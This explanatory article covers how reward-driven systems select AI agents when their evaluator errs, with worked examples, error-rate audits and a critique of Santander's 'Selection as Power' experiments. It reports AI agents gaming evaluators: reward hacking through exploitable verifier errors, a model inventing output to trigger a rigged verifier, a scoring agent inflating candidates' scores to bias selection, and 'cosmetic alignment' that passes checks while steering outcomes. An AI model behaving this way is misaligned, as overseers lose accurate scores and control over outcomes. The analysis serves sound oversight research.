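# Selecting AI agents by reward when the evaluator can be wrong

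## How a system learns which agent to choose, and what it assumes about its evaluator

A selection system is software that repeatedly chooses one of several candidates for a task and adjusts its later choices based on how earlier ones scored. The candidates can be AI agents (programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks), single outputs, or ways of behaving. The evaluator, which produces the score, can be a fixed rule, a suite of software tests, another language model, or a person. A bank might use a selection system to choose which of several fraud-detection agents examines a payment. A software company might use one to send each customer's question to a model that can answer it cheaply.

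Selecting agents by reward is appealing because the system learns which agent is best by trying them, so nobody has to know in advance. But the system relies only on the evaluator's scores, so it comes to favor an agent that scores well for bad reasons just as fast as one that scores well for good reasons. The harm depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes and on how the system turns scores into choices.

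### One round of the loop

For each task, the system picks one agent at random, with some more likely to be picked than others. The agent produces an output, the evaluator scores it, and the system uses the score to raise or lower that agent's chance of getting the next task. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*, studied a loop of this kind on three financial jobs, with seven candidate agents and a score of +1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one. In their model, only the system's preferences among the agents change, not the agents themselves.

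Routers for language models, which send each prompt to one of several models, work in much the same way. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents BaRP, a router that receives only the quality score and cost of the model it picked. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", because a gambler at a row of slot machines learns only about the machine just played. The researchers trained BaRP on benchmark logs that held every model's score, but hid all except the chosen model's. On the kinds of task it had trained on, BaRP averaged 73.6%, against 70.9% for always using the largest model. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) describes another router, MixLLM, that can learn from users' yes-or-no feedback, which makes the user the evaluator.

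### From scores to choices

The system keeps one number for each agent, its preference, written θ. The softmax rule turns these numbers into chances:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (sum of exp(θ(b)) over all agents b)

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing agent a. The exponential makes every term positive, so no agent's probability is zero, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. With two agents, equal preferences give each a probability of 50%. If one agent's preference is higher by 1, its probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its probability is 95%.

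After each round the system adjusts the preferences. Suppose it chose agent a and received reward R. The plain update, as *Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical study of this method, sets it out, is:

- for the chosen agent a: θ(a) ← θ(a) + η × (1 − π(a)) × R
- for every other agent b: θ(b) ← θ(b) − η × π(b) × R

The learning rate η is a positive number that sets the step size. This update is the one-step case of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method, so on average each step moves the preferences in the direction that raises expected reward. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz write the same update more generally, as θ + α × r × ∇ log π, and do not specify the form of π. With softmax preferences, their formula becomes the two lines above. They then add projection, which moves the preferences back inside fixed limits whenever an update pushes them out.

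In an example with a learning rate of 0.2, two agents, A and B, both start with a preference of θ = 0. The system picks A, and the evaluator returns +1. The preference for A rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, and the preference for B falls by the same amount. The difference is now 0.2, so the softmax rule gives A a 55% chance of being chosen next and B a 45% chance. If the score had been −1, these chances would be reversed.

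Nothing in that round compared A with B. A got a reward, so A went up, and B would have gone up in its place had the system picked B and the evaluator accepted its output. The comparison emerges over many rounds. Averaged over the system's random draws, the change in an agent's preference is

η × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is that agent's mean reward and r̄ is the mean reward across all agents, weighted by their current chances. If A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, a perfect evaluator gives them mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.2. At even chances r̄ is 0.4, so A's preference rises by 0.02 a round on average and B's falls by 0.02. B earns more rewards than penalties and still loses ground, because it earns less than the average.

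*Small steps no more* proves that, given unlimited time and no exact ties, this update settles on the agent with the highest mean reward, whatever constant learning rate the designer picks. The evaluator assigns these rewards, so their mean matches the agent's real quality only if the evaluator is good enough.

### What a perfect evaluator has to be

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz avoid that problem by assuming a perfect evaluator. They assume that it never accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one, that it is deterministic, so the same output always gets the same score, and that it has no strategic interaction with the candidates, so no agent can manipulate its own score. They did this to study selection without noisy rewards, which is reasonable for a first experiment. They concede that real evaluators can be noisy, biased or late, and that the system might then concentrate its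 choices on agents that the evaluator mis-scores.

The model also depends on some less obvious conditions. One is that every output is scored in the same round it is produced. In practice, a bank may not learn for weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, and by then the system has made thousands more choices. Often the score never arrives, because checking costs money. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, treat missing scores as the normal case. Their router can get feedback on only a fixed number of prompts, far fewer than it handles.

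The model also assumes the criterion is complete, meaning that one correct-or-wrong verdict captures everything the designer cares about. That may be nearly true for a fraud flag, but it is less plausible for a quarterly business review, another of the jobs in *Selection as Power*, because a summary can get every figure right and still make the one important risk easy to miss.

A system that relies on a single measurement of its evaluator's error rate assumes that the rate won't change. This assumption is unnecessary with a perfect evaluator, whose error rate is always zero. Suppose an evaluator accepts 5% of agent A's wrong outputs and 40% of agent B's. If the system uses both agents equally and both are wrong equally often, the evaluator accepts 22.5% of wrong outputs overall. As the system chooses B more often, that figure climbs towards 40%, although neither the agents nor the evaluator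 has changed. Changes in the agents can also move the rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, cites a checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, and a slow, trusted check establishes that 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. The evaluator's verdicts on the same outputs are:

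| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All outputs | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, here 12 out of 40, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. The agent's true accuracy is 60%, but the selection system can measure only its acceptance rate, which is 66%.

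Youden's index combines the two error rates into one number, J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. For the rates in the table, J = 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. W. J. Youden proposed the index in 1950 for rating medical tests. According to the commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a test with J = 1 is always correct, one with J = 0 is useless, and one with J below 0 is misleading.

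For a selection system, J has a more concrete meaning. If the evaluator makes errors at the same rates for every agent, then

acceptance rate = false positive rate + J × true accuracy

For the agent in the table, this gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66, as expected. A better agent, with a true accuracy of 80%, would have an acceptance rate of 78%. The agents' acceptance rates differ by only 12 points, although their accuracies differ by 20, because every difference in accuracy is multiplied by J. If J is 0, all agents have the same acceptance rate, and if J is negative, the worse agent has the higher rate.

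Plain agreement with the truth is a poor substitute for J. The evaluator in the table is right on 82 outputs out of 100, but one that accepted everything would be right on 60 and have a J of 0. The formula uses false positives as a share of the wrong outputs, so the 12 false positives in the table enter it as 30%, not as 12% of all verdicts. Published tables do not always make clear which share they report. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists one evaluator of medical answers with 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. Those figures add up to 100, so they are shares of all verdicts, and putting them into the formula would make the evaluator look better than it is.

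### Errors with the same rate and different consequences

J measures how often an evaluator errs, but not which outputs it gets wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) use the latter to distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct. For example, a clerk typing up exam results might hit the wrong key once in fifty entries. No pupil can cause or prevent these mistakes, and their rate stays the same however the pupils change.

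A systematic error is correlated with some feature of the task, the output or the agent, so it recurs. For example, a teacher who marks "0.5" wrong because the answer key gives "1/2" will repeat the mistake whenever a pupil answers in decimals.

Gupta and Joshi single out a dangerous subset, exploitable errors. These are systematic false positives that a candidate can learn to trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce the habit. For example, if an essay marker passes anything longer than five pages, pupils soon learn to write more than five pages. Many systematic errors are not exploitable. The teacher with the decimals problem withholds credit, so a pupil gains nothing by provoking the mistake. A wrong entry in the answer key for question seven gives undeserved credit, but only on that question, and pupils do not choose the questions.

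All of these can produce the same table. J is 0.6 whether the 12 false positives above are scattered at random or all contain one particular phrase. In controlled experiments on arithmetic, Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate at the start of training did not predict how training would end, and that some evaluators with very low initial false positive rates harmed training the most.

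A misspecified reward differs from a mistaken verdict because it measures the wrong thing, so it can do harm even when every verdict is accurate. Suppose a delivery firm ranks its couriers by the share of parcels that arrive on time. If a faulty scanner logs a punctual delivery as late, a better scanner fixes the mistake. But couriers who throw parcels over fences to save time can rank highly even if the scanner works perfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues found both problems when they trained a language model on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. A stronger evaluator made far fewer mistakes in applying the rubric. Yet judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

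The distinction between the two problems depends on what the designer intended. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Accepting it is correct if the designer wanted right answers, but a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning. So anyone who wants to count errors has to write down the intended criterion first.

### What model training has to do with choosing agents

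Much of the evidence on faulty evaluators comes from a neighbouring field, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR trains a language model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to one problem, a verifier (this field's word for the evaluator) scores each as 1 or 0, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

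The most widely used version, GRPO, compares each answer's score with its group's average. If the verifier accepts one answer out of four, the average is 0.25, so the accepted answer scores 0.75 above it and the other three score 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the spread of the scores, then makes the model more likely to give the answer above the average and less likely to give those below. The selection update does the same on average with agents, through the term r(a) − r̄.

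Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, make the connection explicit. They sort a model's possible answers to a problem into recurring ways of reasoning and treat each one as an arm of a slot machine. The resulting dynamics resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology,

rate of change of p(i) = p(i) × (f(i) − f̄)

where p(i) is the share of answers that use approach i, f(i) is its average score after the comparison with the group, and f̄ is the mean of those scores across all approaches. Approaches above the average spread and the rest shrink. Replace "approach" with "agent" and this is a selection system, apart from differences in speed. With random errors, the sign of J alone decides in their model whether correct or incorrect approaches spread. Nor does the mechanism care why an option scores well: as Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier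 accepts, false positives included.

GRPO compares several answers to the same problem, so an easy problem raises all their scores equally. A selection system usually tries only one agent per task, so an agent that happens to draw easy tasks looks better than it is until enough rounds have passed for task difficulty to average out. Learning is therefore likely to be noisier in a selection system than an RLVR experiment with the same evaluator would suggest.

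A bigger difference is that a model in training, unlike a fixed agent, can develop new behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues rigged a verifier to accept any answer containing the word "python", the model began writing Python-like code and making up the output, and its arithmetic collapsed. A selection system with the same verifier could only shift its choices towards an agent that already wrote "python" a lot, so the loophole would do no harm if the pool contained no such agent.

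Whether training gives a model new behaviour remains in dispute. In the model of Rad and colleagues, an approach that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so training only changes how often existing approaches are used, much as selection changes how often each agent in a fixed set is chosen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training can produce new skills. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step problem only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵), which in practice is hard to distinguish from never. At 70% per step, the figure is 17%. They trained models on single steps only and found that the models could then solve multi-step problems that had been out of reach. On either view, training can make a behaviour common even if it was initially too rare for an auditor to find in any reasonable sample of outputs. A sample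 of a fixed agent's outputs, by contrast, stays informative as long as the tasks stay similar.

The agents treated as fixed often change, though. Wei and colleagues observe that the quality of the models a router chooses among changes over time. If a developer retrains an agent on the selection system's scores, that agent is in effect a model in training, and the experimental findings on exploitable errors in RLVR then apply to it much more directly.

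## A governed selection system tested with a perfect evaluator

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, of the AI lab at the Spanish bank Grupo Santander, published two papers in early 2026 on how to stop a selection system from giving one agent too much power. *Towards Selection as Power*, published in February, makes the general argument and tests a system with fixed settings. *Selection as Power*, published in March, tests a system that learns from reward within limits that the learning cannot change. This second experiment assumes a perfect evaluator.

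### Why choosing the options is a form of power

The February paper argues that much of the risk in regulated work arises before anyone makes a decision, when a system settles which options the decision-maker will see. An agent has what the paper calls "selection power" if it can shape the list of candidates, control which get through, or influence how they are described.

Suppose an agent prepares options for a bank's credit committee. It leaves out a sound restructuring plan and presents two others, describing one of them mainly by its drawbacks. Both options comply with the rules, the logs are complete, and the committee makes the final decision, but the agent has still largely determined the outcome. The paper's term for this is "cosmetic alignment", meaning that a system passes every procedural check yet steers results away from what its owners intended.

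Common safeguards can easily miss the loss of a good option at an earlier stage. Training an agent on human feedback shapes its goals, a runtime filter blocks forbidden actions, and a rule engine approves or rejects only the options that reach it. This part of the argument seems right. The paper also makes a stronger claim, with much less support, that selection power is often a dominant source of risk where stakes are high and actions are irreversible. It refers to past incidents without describing any, and its experiments do not compare selection failures with failures of reasoning or of goals.

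### Taking the choice away from the scorer

Their remedy is to let an agent score the candidates but not choose among them. The candidates are themselves AI agents for financial work. The system handles each task in four steps:

1. A fixed generator, with no learned settings, lists candidates for the task. It deliberately lists more than the task needs.
2. A scoring agent rates each candidate on utility, risk and stability, and writes arguments for and against it. It cannot add or remove candidates.
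3. A filter, which the authors call the reducer, removes candidates that break a rule and evens out scores that are too spread out. It keeps only those candidates that no other candidate beats across the board, limits how many can come from one category, and applies minimum scores. A weighted lottery then picks from what is left.
4. A final gate checks that each surviving candidate has arguments on both sides and the required disclosures, and shuffles their order.

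An outside source commits to the lottery's random numbers before scoring begins and reveals them only afterwards, so the scoring agent cannot adjust its scores to suit the draw. If anomalies recur, a circuit breaker halts the output until a person has reviewed it.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the design on fifteen tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and quarterly business reviews. They disabled or altered safeguards in turn and had the scoring agent try five kinds of attack. With every safeguard on, 45.3% of attacks still succeeded, meaning they biased what the system presented without triggering a block. Averaged over all configurations, inflating a favoured candidate's scores worked 83.3% of the time, and placing every score just above the minimum worked 74.8% of the time. Tampering with the order of presentation never worked. Removing the limits on categories raised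 the overall success rate to 57.3%, but removing the exploration quota, which is supposed to keep less favoured candidates under consideration, left it at 45.3%.

The February paper measures concentration as the favourite's chance of getting through minus the chance it would have if all the surfaced candidates were equally likely. With every safeguard on, this index averaged 0.814, so the favourite must have got through more than 81% of the time. The paper responds that the aim was to stop an agent from guaranteeing an outcome, not to give all candidates equal chances. That distinction is fair, but an agent could still have a lot of influence over an outcome without guaranteeing it.

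The figure is also hard to reconcile with the lottery's settings, m = 2 and k = 1, which suggest that two or three candidates surfaced each time. By the printed formula, the index cannot exceed 0.5 with two candidates or 0.67 with three. The results also include no conventional pipeline that ranks by a single score, although the abstract says that the design limits selection power compared with such pipelines. The paper does acknowledge that most combinations of safeguard and attack had only a few runs.

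### Learning inside fixed limits

In March, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz kept the fixed generator and made the next two steps adaptive. After each reward r, the system updates two sets of parameters:

- scoring: θ ← Π_C(θ + α × r × ∇ log π)
- filtering: φ ← Π_G(φ + β × r × ∇ L(φ))

The first line is the plain REINFORCE update with projection added. The second updates the filtering parameters φ, which include the minimum scores, the diversity quotas and the amount of exploration. The learning rates are α and β, and L is a differentiable stand-in for selection quality. The paper gives no formula for L, so nobody could reproduce the filtering update from the text alone.

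Projection, written Π, returns the parameters to the nearest point in C or G, the sets of permitted values. People outside the learning process define these sets. For example, suppose there are two agents and neither may have more than a 95% chance of selection. Under the softmax rule, their preferences can then differ by at most 2.94. If an update pushes the difference to 3.2, which would give the favourite a 96.1% chance, projection lowers the favourite's preference by 0.13 and raises the other's by the same amount.

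Each time projection moves a parameter, the system records the event and can block the output, slow down or send an alert. Governance debt is the share of rounds in which projection moves a parameter. A high debt means rewards keep pushing the system against its limits. In the February paper, the same term meant the share of runs that ended blocked or without any action, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

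The main outcome is selection concentration, the selection probability of the most favoured agent, averaged over tasks. This measure is narrower than the concern about power in the February paper. A system could spread its work evenly over seven agents and still give the decision-maker a slanted account of their results, which selection concentration would not measure.

### The experiment

Each of the seven agents has a profile covering risk, stability, speed, auditability and regulatory compliance. The three scenarios are the same as in February, with five task variants each. Each run lasts 250 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.05. The reward is synthetic and based on the agents' features, so a formula determines what counts as correct, rather than an investigator examining a real payment.

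De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz compared four architectures. The first does not learn; the second is a fixed top-k rule that always takes the highest-scoring candidates, with no diversity requirement; the third learns without limits; and the fourth learns with limits. Those limits are a minimum exploration probability of 0.1, a maximum concentration whose value the paper does not give, at least two diversity categories, and a cap of 0.18 on the spread of scores.

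The paper's table reports the two learning architectures only at the higher rate, 0.05:

| Scenario | Architecture | Mean reward | Mean concentration | Final concentration | Governance debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | No learning | 0.222 | 0.258 | 0.269 | 0 |
| | Fixed top-k rule | 0.422 | 0.239 | 0.268 | 0 |
| | Learning, no limits | 0.362 | 0.742 | 1.000 | 0 |
| | Learning with limits | 0.358 | 0.669 | 0.942 | 0.004 |
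| Payments monitoring | No learning | 0.165 | 0.256 | 0.222 | 0 |
| | Fixed top-k rule | 0.436 | 0.231 | 0.219 | 0 |
| | Learning, no limits | 0.374 | 0.755 | 0.985 | 0 |
| | Learning with limits | 0.372 | 0.744 | 0.950 | 0.188 |
| Business review | No learning | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.217 | 0 |
| | Fixed top-k rule | 0.288 | 0.223 | 0.215 | 0 |
| | Learning, no limits | 0.283 | 0.433 | 0.442 | 0 |
| | Learning with limits | 0.283 | 0.433 | 0.442 | 0 |

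Each reward is +1 or −1, so a mean reward of R means that a fraction (1 + R) / 2 of the outputs were correct. In fraud detection, the system that does not learn was right 61.1% of the time. Learning raised this to 68.1% without limits and 67.9% with them.

The paper concludes that reinforcement without limits collapses into choosing one agent, and that projection prevents this with little downside. The claim about collapse holds in two of the three scenarios. In the business review, the favourite's probability was only 0.442 after 250 rounds without limits. It might have kept rising in a longer run, but the table does not show a collapse. The paper also reports that learning with limits consistently ended at a lower concentration than learning without them, but the two rows for the business review are identical because no limit took effect.

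Projection guarantees that the limited system stays below its ceiling, so that result is hardly a finding. The ceiling could have reduced the reward substantially, but it did not. In fraud detection, the difference in mean reward was 0.004, which comes to half a correct output over 250 rounds. But a small difference is to be expected when the ceiling hardly changes which agent gets the work.

In the fraud results, a governance debt of 0.004 means that a limit acted in about one round out of 250. Both systems started at a concentration of 0.259, but mean concentration over the whole run was 0.669 with limits and 0.742 without. One intervention per run seems too few to explain the gap. The runs may have diverged by chance, or some limit may have worked in a way that the count leaves out. The paper does not report how many random seeds it averaged over or how much the results varied between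 them, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap is noise.

The limits acted much more often in payments monitoring, in 18.8% of rounds, or about 47 out of 250. The paper does not report whether the system then blocked the output or only logged an alert. If it blocked the output, it would be hard to use, because it would stop for almost one task in five. If it only logged alerts, staff would probably learn to ignore them, especially as these alerts arose with an evaluator that made no mistakes.

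### A fixed rule that earned more

The fixed top-k rule had the highest mean reward in all three scenarios. It was right 71.1% of the time in fraud detection and 71.8% in payments monitoring, about three points ahead of either learning system. In the business review its lead was very small.

There are two likely reasons. A learning system spends its early rounds trying weaker agents, and the table averages over the whole run, so the learners may have caught up by the end. The rule may also have had an advantage because it ranks agents by scores based on their features, and the reward was itself a function of features. With real tasks, where nobody knows in advance which features predict correct work, a fixed rule could do much worse. Still, anyone building such a system should compare it with a simple fixed rule before adding learning and the controls it needs.

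The top-k rows also show a weakness in the concentration measure. Their final concentration is between 0.215 and 0.268, about the same as for the system that does not learn. But de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz also plotted how often each system used its most-used agent, and under the top-k rule one agent dominated from the first rounds. The measure is calculated from the probabilities stored in the system, and a rule that always takes the top scores need not follow those probabilities. An operator who wants to know which agents are being chosen should count the actual choices.

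### How much a ceiling near 0.95 protects

Concentrating selection on one agent is not obviously a problem when the evaluator is perfect. If one agent really is the best, a system meant to produce correct outputs should use it nearly all the time. The safety argument for a ceiling is that the favourite might be the wrong agent, either because of luck in the early rounds or because the evaluator misjudges it. The experiment assumes a perfect evaluator, so it excludes the risk of misjudgement.

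A ceiling of 0.95 gives very little protection against bad outputs. If the favourite is right 60% of the time and another agent is right 80% of the time, a system stuck on the favourite is 60% accurate. If all the remaining tasks go to the better agent, a ceiling of 0.95 raises accuracy to 61%, and a ceiling of 0.5 raises it to 70%.

The 95% ceiling does more to help the system recover after it has come to favor the worse agent. With the same two agents, a learning rate of 0.05 and a perfect evaluator, a system that starts with a 95% chance of choosing the worse agent needs about 620 rounds to return to even chances, based on the average update. Starting from 99.9%, it needs about 25,000 because it so rarely tries the better agent. A run of 250 rounds is too short to show this benefit. If the evaluator wrongly scores the worse agent higher, however, the updates never correct the mistake,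 and the ceiling only limits that agent's chance of selection to 95%.

There is also little evidence about the other agents. Over 250 rounds at the ceiling, the six agents other than the favourite get 12 or 13 tasks between them, or about two each. Two tasks are too few to tell an agent that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. A bank that handles thousands of payments a day would quickly collect enough cases, provided it keeps the verdicts and looks at them.

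### What a minimum exploration probability of 0.1 could mean

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz report only one numerical limit on selection chances, a minimum exploration probability of 0.1, and they do not say how the system applies it. It could be the minimum chance of selection for every agent. With n agents and a minimum of p, the favourite's chance is then at most 1 − (n − 1) × p. Or the system could make 10% of its choices at random, with equal chances for all agents. If ε is the share of random choices, the favourite's chance is then at most 1 − ε + ε/n, because random choices can also select the favourite.

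| How the system might apply 0.1 | Highest possible concentration | Compatible with the reported 0.942 and 0.950? |
|---|---|---|
| Every one of seven agents has at least 0.1 | 0.40 | No |
| Each of two shortlisted agents has at least 0.1 | 0.90 | No |
| 10% of choices are random among seven agents | 0.914 | No |
| 10% of choices are random among two shortlisted agents | 0.95 | Yes |

The exploration minimum cannot have been a floor for each of the seven agents, because even the business review, where no limit took effect, ended at 0.442, above the 0.40 that such a floor would allow. Random choice between two shortlisted agents fits best and matches the payments result of 0.950 exactly. The lottery setting m = 2 in the February paper may also support this explanation, but the March paper does not report that setting. It is just as possible that the separate maximum on concentration was 0.95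 and produced the plateau, while the exploration minimum did something else.

With seven agents, a true floor of 0.1 would give every agent at least 25 tasks in 250 rounds, and none could handle more than 40% of the work. Under the reading that fits the results, one agent can handle 95%. Because the readings differ this much, a specification that reuses the value 0.1 also has to give the formula and the number of agents it covers.

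### Whether anyone has tested it with an evaluator that errs

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz list the perfect evaluator first among their limitations. They leave open whether projection would still be enough if the evaluator systematically mis-scored some agents.

In practice, an evaluator's error rate can depend on which model or agent it judges. *Checking the Checkers* cited an evaluator with this problem, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that one judge built on the language model GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of AI agents' failed attempts, depending on the agent.

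The Santander lab has not addressed the question in its later work. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, May 2026) tested five multi-agent designs on contradictory, ambiguous and outdated banking prompts. Average quality fell by about a third. The judge was again deterministic, and the experiment had no component that learned which design to prefer.

In September, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, proposed a different approach to authority. Rewards automatically raise an agent's share of the work in the March system. Under the September proposal, an upgrade in authority needs documented human approval, a time limit and a plan for reversing it, while a violation can trigger an immediate downgrade. This would make it harder for a bad agent to gain authority through a run of wrong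 scores, provided the people approving upgrades do not rely on the same scores. The paper does not cite either *Selection as Power* paper or attribute the change to their results.

Its simulation of lending also assumes perfect measurement. It has 200 credit-scoring components and two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy, one of which has sparser records. When each component was checked only on its own, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, though every check passed. A control that monitored the whole population held the gap at 0.052, but it had direct access to the true gap. The paper calls this idealised and leaves noisy data for later field tests.

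The closest experiment comes from outside the lab. In *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026), a language model answered questions using one of eleven prompting strategies, such as reasoning step by step. An evaluator compared each answer with one produced by a standard strategy. A win multiplied the chosen strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplied it by 0.96, but no weight could fall below 0.001. Liu measured concentration as the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so equal weights give 0. Concentration reached 1.464 with GPT-4o as the evaluator and 0.716 with coin flips. It was 0.251 when a correctness check replaced the evaluator on tasks with checkable answers.

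These figures are only weak evidence that a biased evaluator concentrates selection far more than an accurate one. The standard strategy was also one of the eleven candidates, which gave it an advantage. The correctness check often produced ties, which left the weights unchanged and so kept the index low. The update rule printed in the paper also cannot produce the main result. If all strategies started with equal weights, one that won all 16 rounds would hold about 26% of the total weight, but Liu reports 48.4% for the leading strategy.

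Liu's follow-up, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), gives another reason for caution. Liu reran a related test of whether preferences learned on text tasks carry over to visual ones. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the effect was strong in all eight runs in May and absent from all eight in June. It returned on June 27, when Liu accessed the model through a different supplier.

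Even a flawless version of this experiment would provide little evidence about projection. With a floor of 0.001 under each of eleven weights, one strategy can still take 99% of the choices, and no strategy came near that share. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test in which the evaluator errs and the limit on selection is tight enough to affect the outcome.

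## Measuring how often the evaluator is wrong

A selection system's own records cannot show how often its evaluator is wrong. They contain every output and score, but a wrong output that the evaluator accepted looks the same as a correct one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a version of this for model training. If a model gives the same answers and receives the same scores in two cases, training runs identically in both, even if every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in the other. No program that reads only the training record can tell the two cases apart, however detailed the record is. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but dropping that assumption would only add to the possibilities consistent with the record.

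The missing information has to come from an audit, which means checking a sample of outputs with a slower, more trusted method.

### The steps of an audit

1. Write down what counts as a correct output.
2. Draw a random sample from the outputs that the agents produced in real use, including outputs that the evaluator rejected. Record the agent, the type of task, the evaluator's version and its verdict.
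3. Establish the truth about each output by the trusted method. Whoever does this should not see the evaluator's verdict.
4. Calculate the false positive rate from the wrong outputs and the false negative rate from the correct ones, each with an interval that reflects the sample size.
5. Calculate both rates again for each agent and each type of task.
6. Repeat the audit whenever an agent, the evaluator or the mix of tasks changes, and at regular intervals in between.

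The third step usually takes the most work, and researchers have found some ways to reduce it. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided human labelling by starting from answers known to be correct. Xin rewrote each answer in ways that preserve its meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be a false negative. Xin also made changes that alter the meaning, for example adding 1 to a number, so any acceptance had to be a false positive. This produced 307,420 verdicts across four mathematics checkers. The method is good at finding faults in a checker, but it does not predict how often the checker will be wrong in use, because agents do not produce these variants equally often.

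Another option is to treat a stronger automatic method's labels as correct and have people check some of them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label 8,000 mathematics answers against reference solutions. They compared its labels with human judgments on 1,000 examples and found a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

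The human check matters because a stronger method can still be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and used an extended suite with about 105 tests per task as the reference. During training, 2,821 programs earned reward by passing the original tests but failed the extended ones. Zhang audited all of them under written rules and found that only 47.57% were wrong. Treating the extended tests as the truth would therefore have roughly doubled the count of false positives.

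### An audit with numbers

Suppose a bank uses two agents, A and B, to examine payments, and a language model evaluates their work. An investigator checks 200 outputs from each agent without seeing the model's verdicts and finds that each agent was right 150 times.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Correct outputs that the evaluator rejected | 9 | 6 | 15 |
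| Wrong outputs | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that the evaluator accepted | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| False negative rate | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 95% interval for the false positive rate | 4% to 21% | 19% to 44% | 13% to 29% |
| Youden's index (J) | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Acceptance rate | 73% | 79.5% | 76.25% |

These are Wilson intervals, which Xin also used. If the evaluator made x errors on n outputs, and p = x/n, the 95% interval is

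(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The simpler textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when errors are rare. If the evaluator had accepted none of 50 wrong outputs, this interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if the audit had proved that false positives never happen. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 7%.

The evaluator's acceptance rate in the last column is close to the true accuracy of 75% only because 20 false positives and 15 false negatives nearly cancel out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reading a judge's acceptance rate as accuracy for this reason. The separate columns show that the evaluator accepts B's work 6.5 points more often even though the agents are equally good, so a selection system would move towards B. The two intervals for the false positive rate overlap slightly, but if the true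 rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

Breaking the results down by task as well leaves little data in each group. If agent A's 50 wrong outputs are split evenly among five types of task, each type has ten, and one false positive out of ten gives an interval from 2% to 40%. But some errors follow such a sharp pattern that a few examples are enough to reveal it. One checker Xin tested allowed a relative error of 0.01%. Among answers that were off by one, it rejected all those where the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all the others. Its overall false positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, describes neither group. An auditor of payments should therefore look at small and large amounts separately.

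A common shortcut is to check only the outputs that the evaluator accepted, since those are the ones customers see. In the table, 20 of the 305 accepted outputs (6.6%) are wrong. This figure is useful, but it differs from the false positive rate, which is 20%, and it gives no information about false negatives.

Checking equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs causes a similar problem unless the auditor weights the results. Suppose the evaluator accepts 6,100 outputs and rejects 1,900, and the auditor checks 200 of each, finding 13 wrong outputs among the accepted and 168 among the rejected. Dividing 13 by the 181 wrong outputs found gives a false positive rate of 7%. Scaling the samples up to the full totals gives about 397 wrong outputs accepted and 1,596 rejected, so the correct rate is 397 divided by 1,993, or about 20%.

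### How many outputs to check

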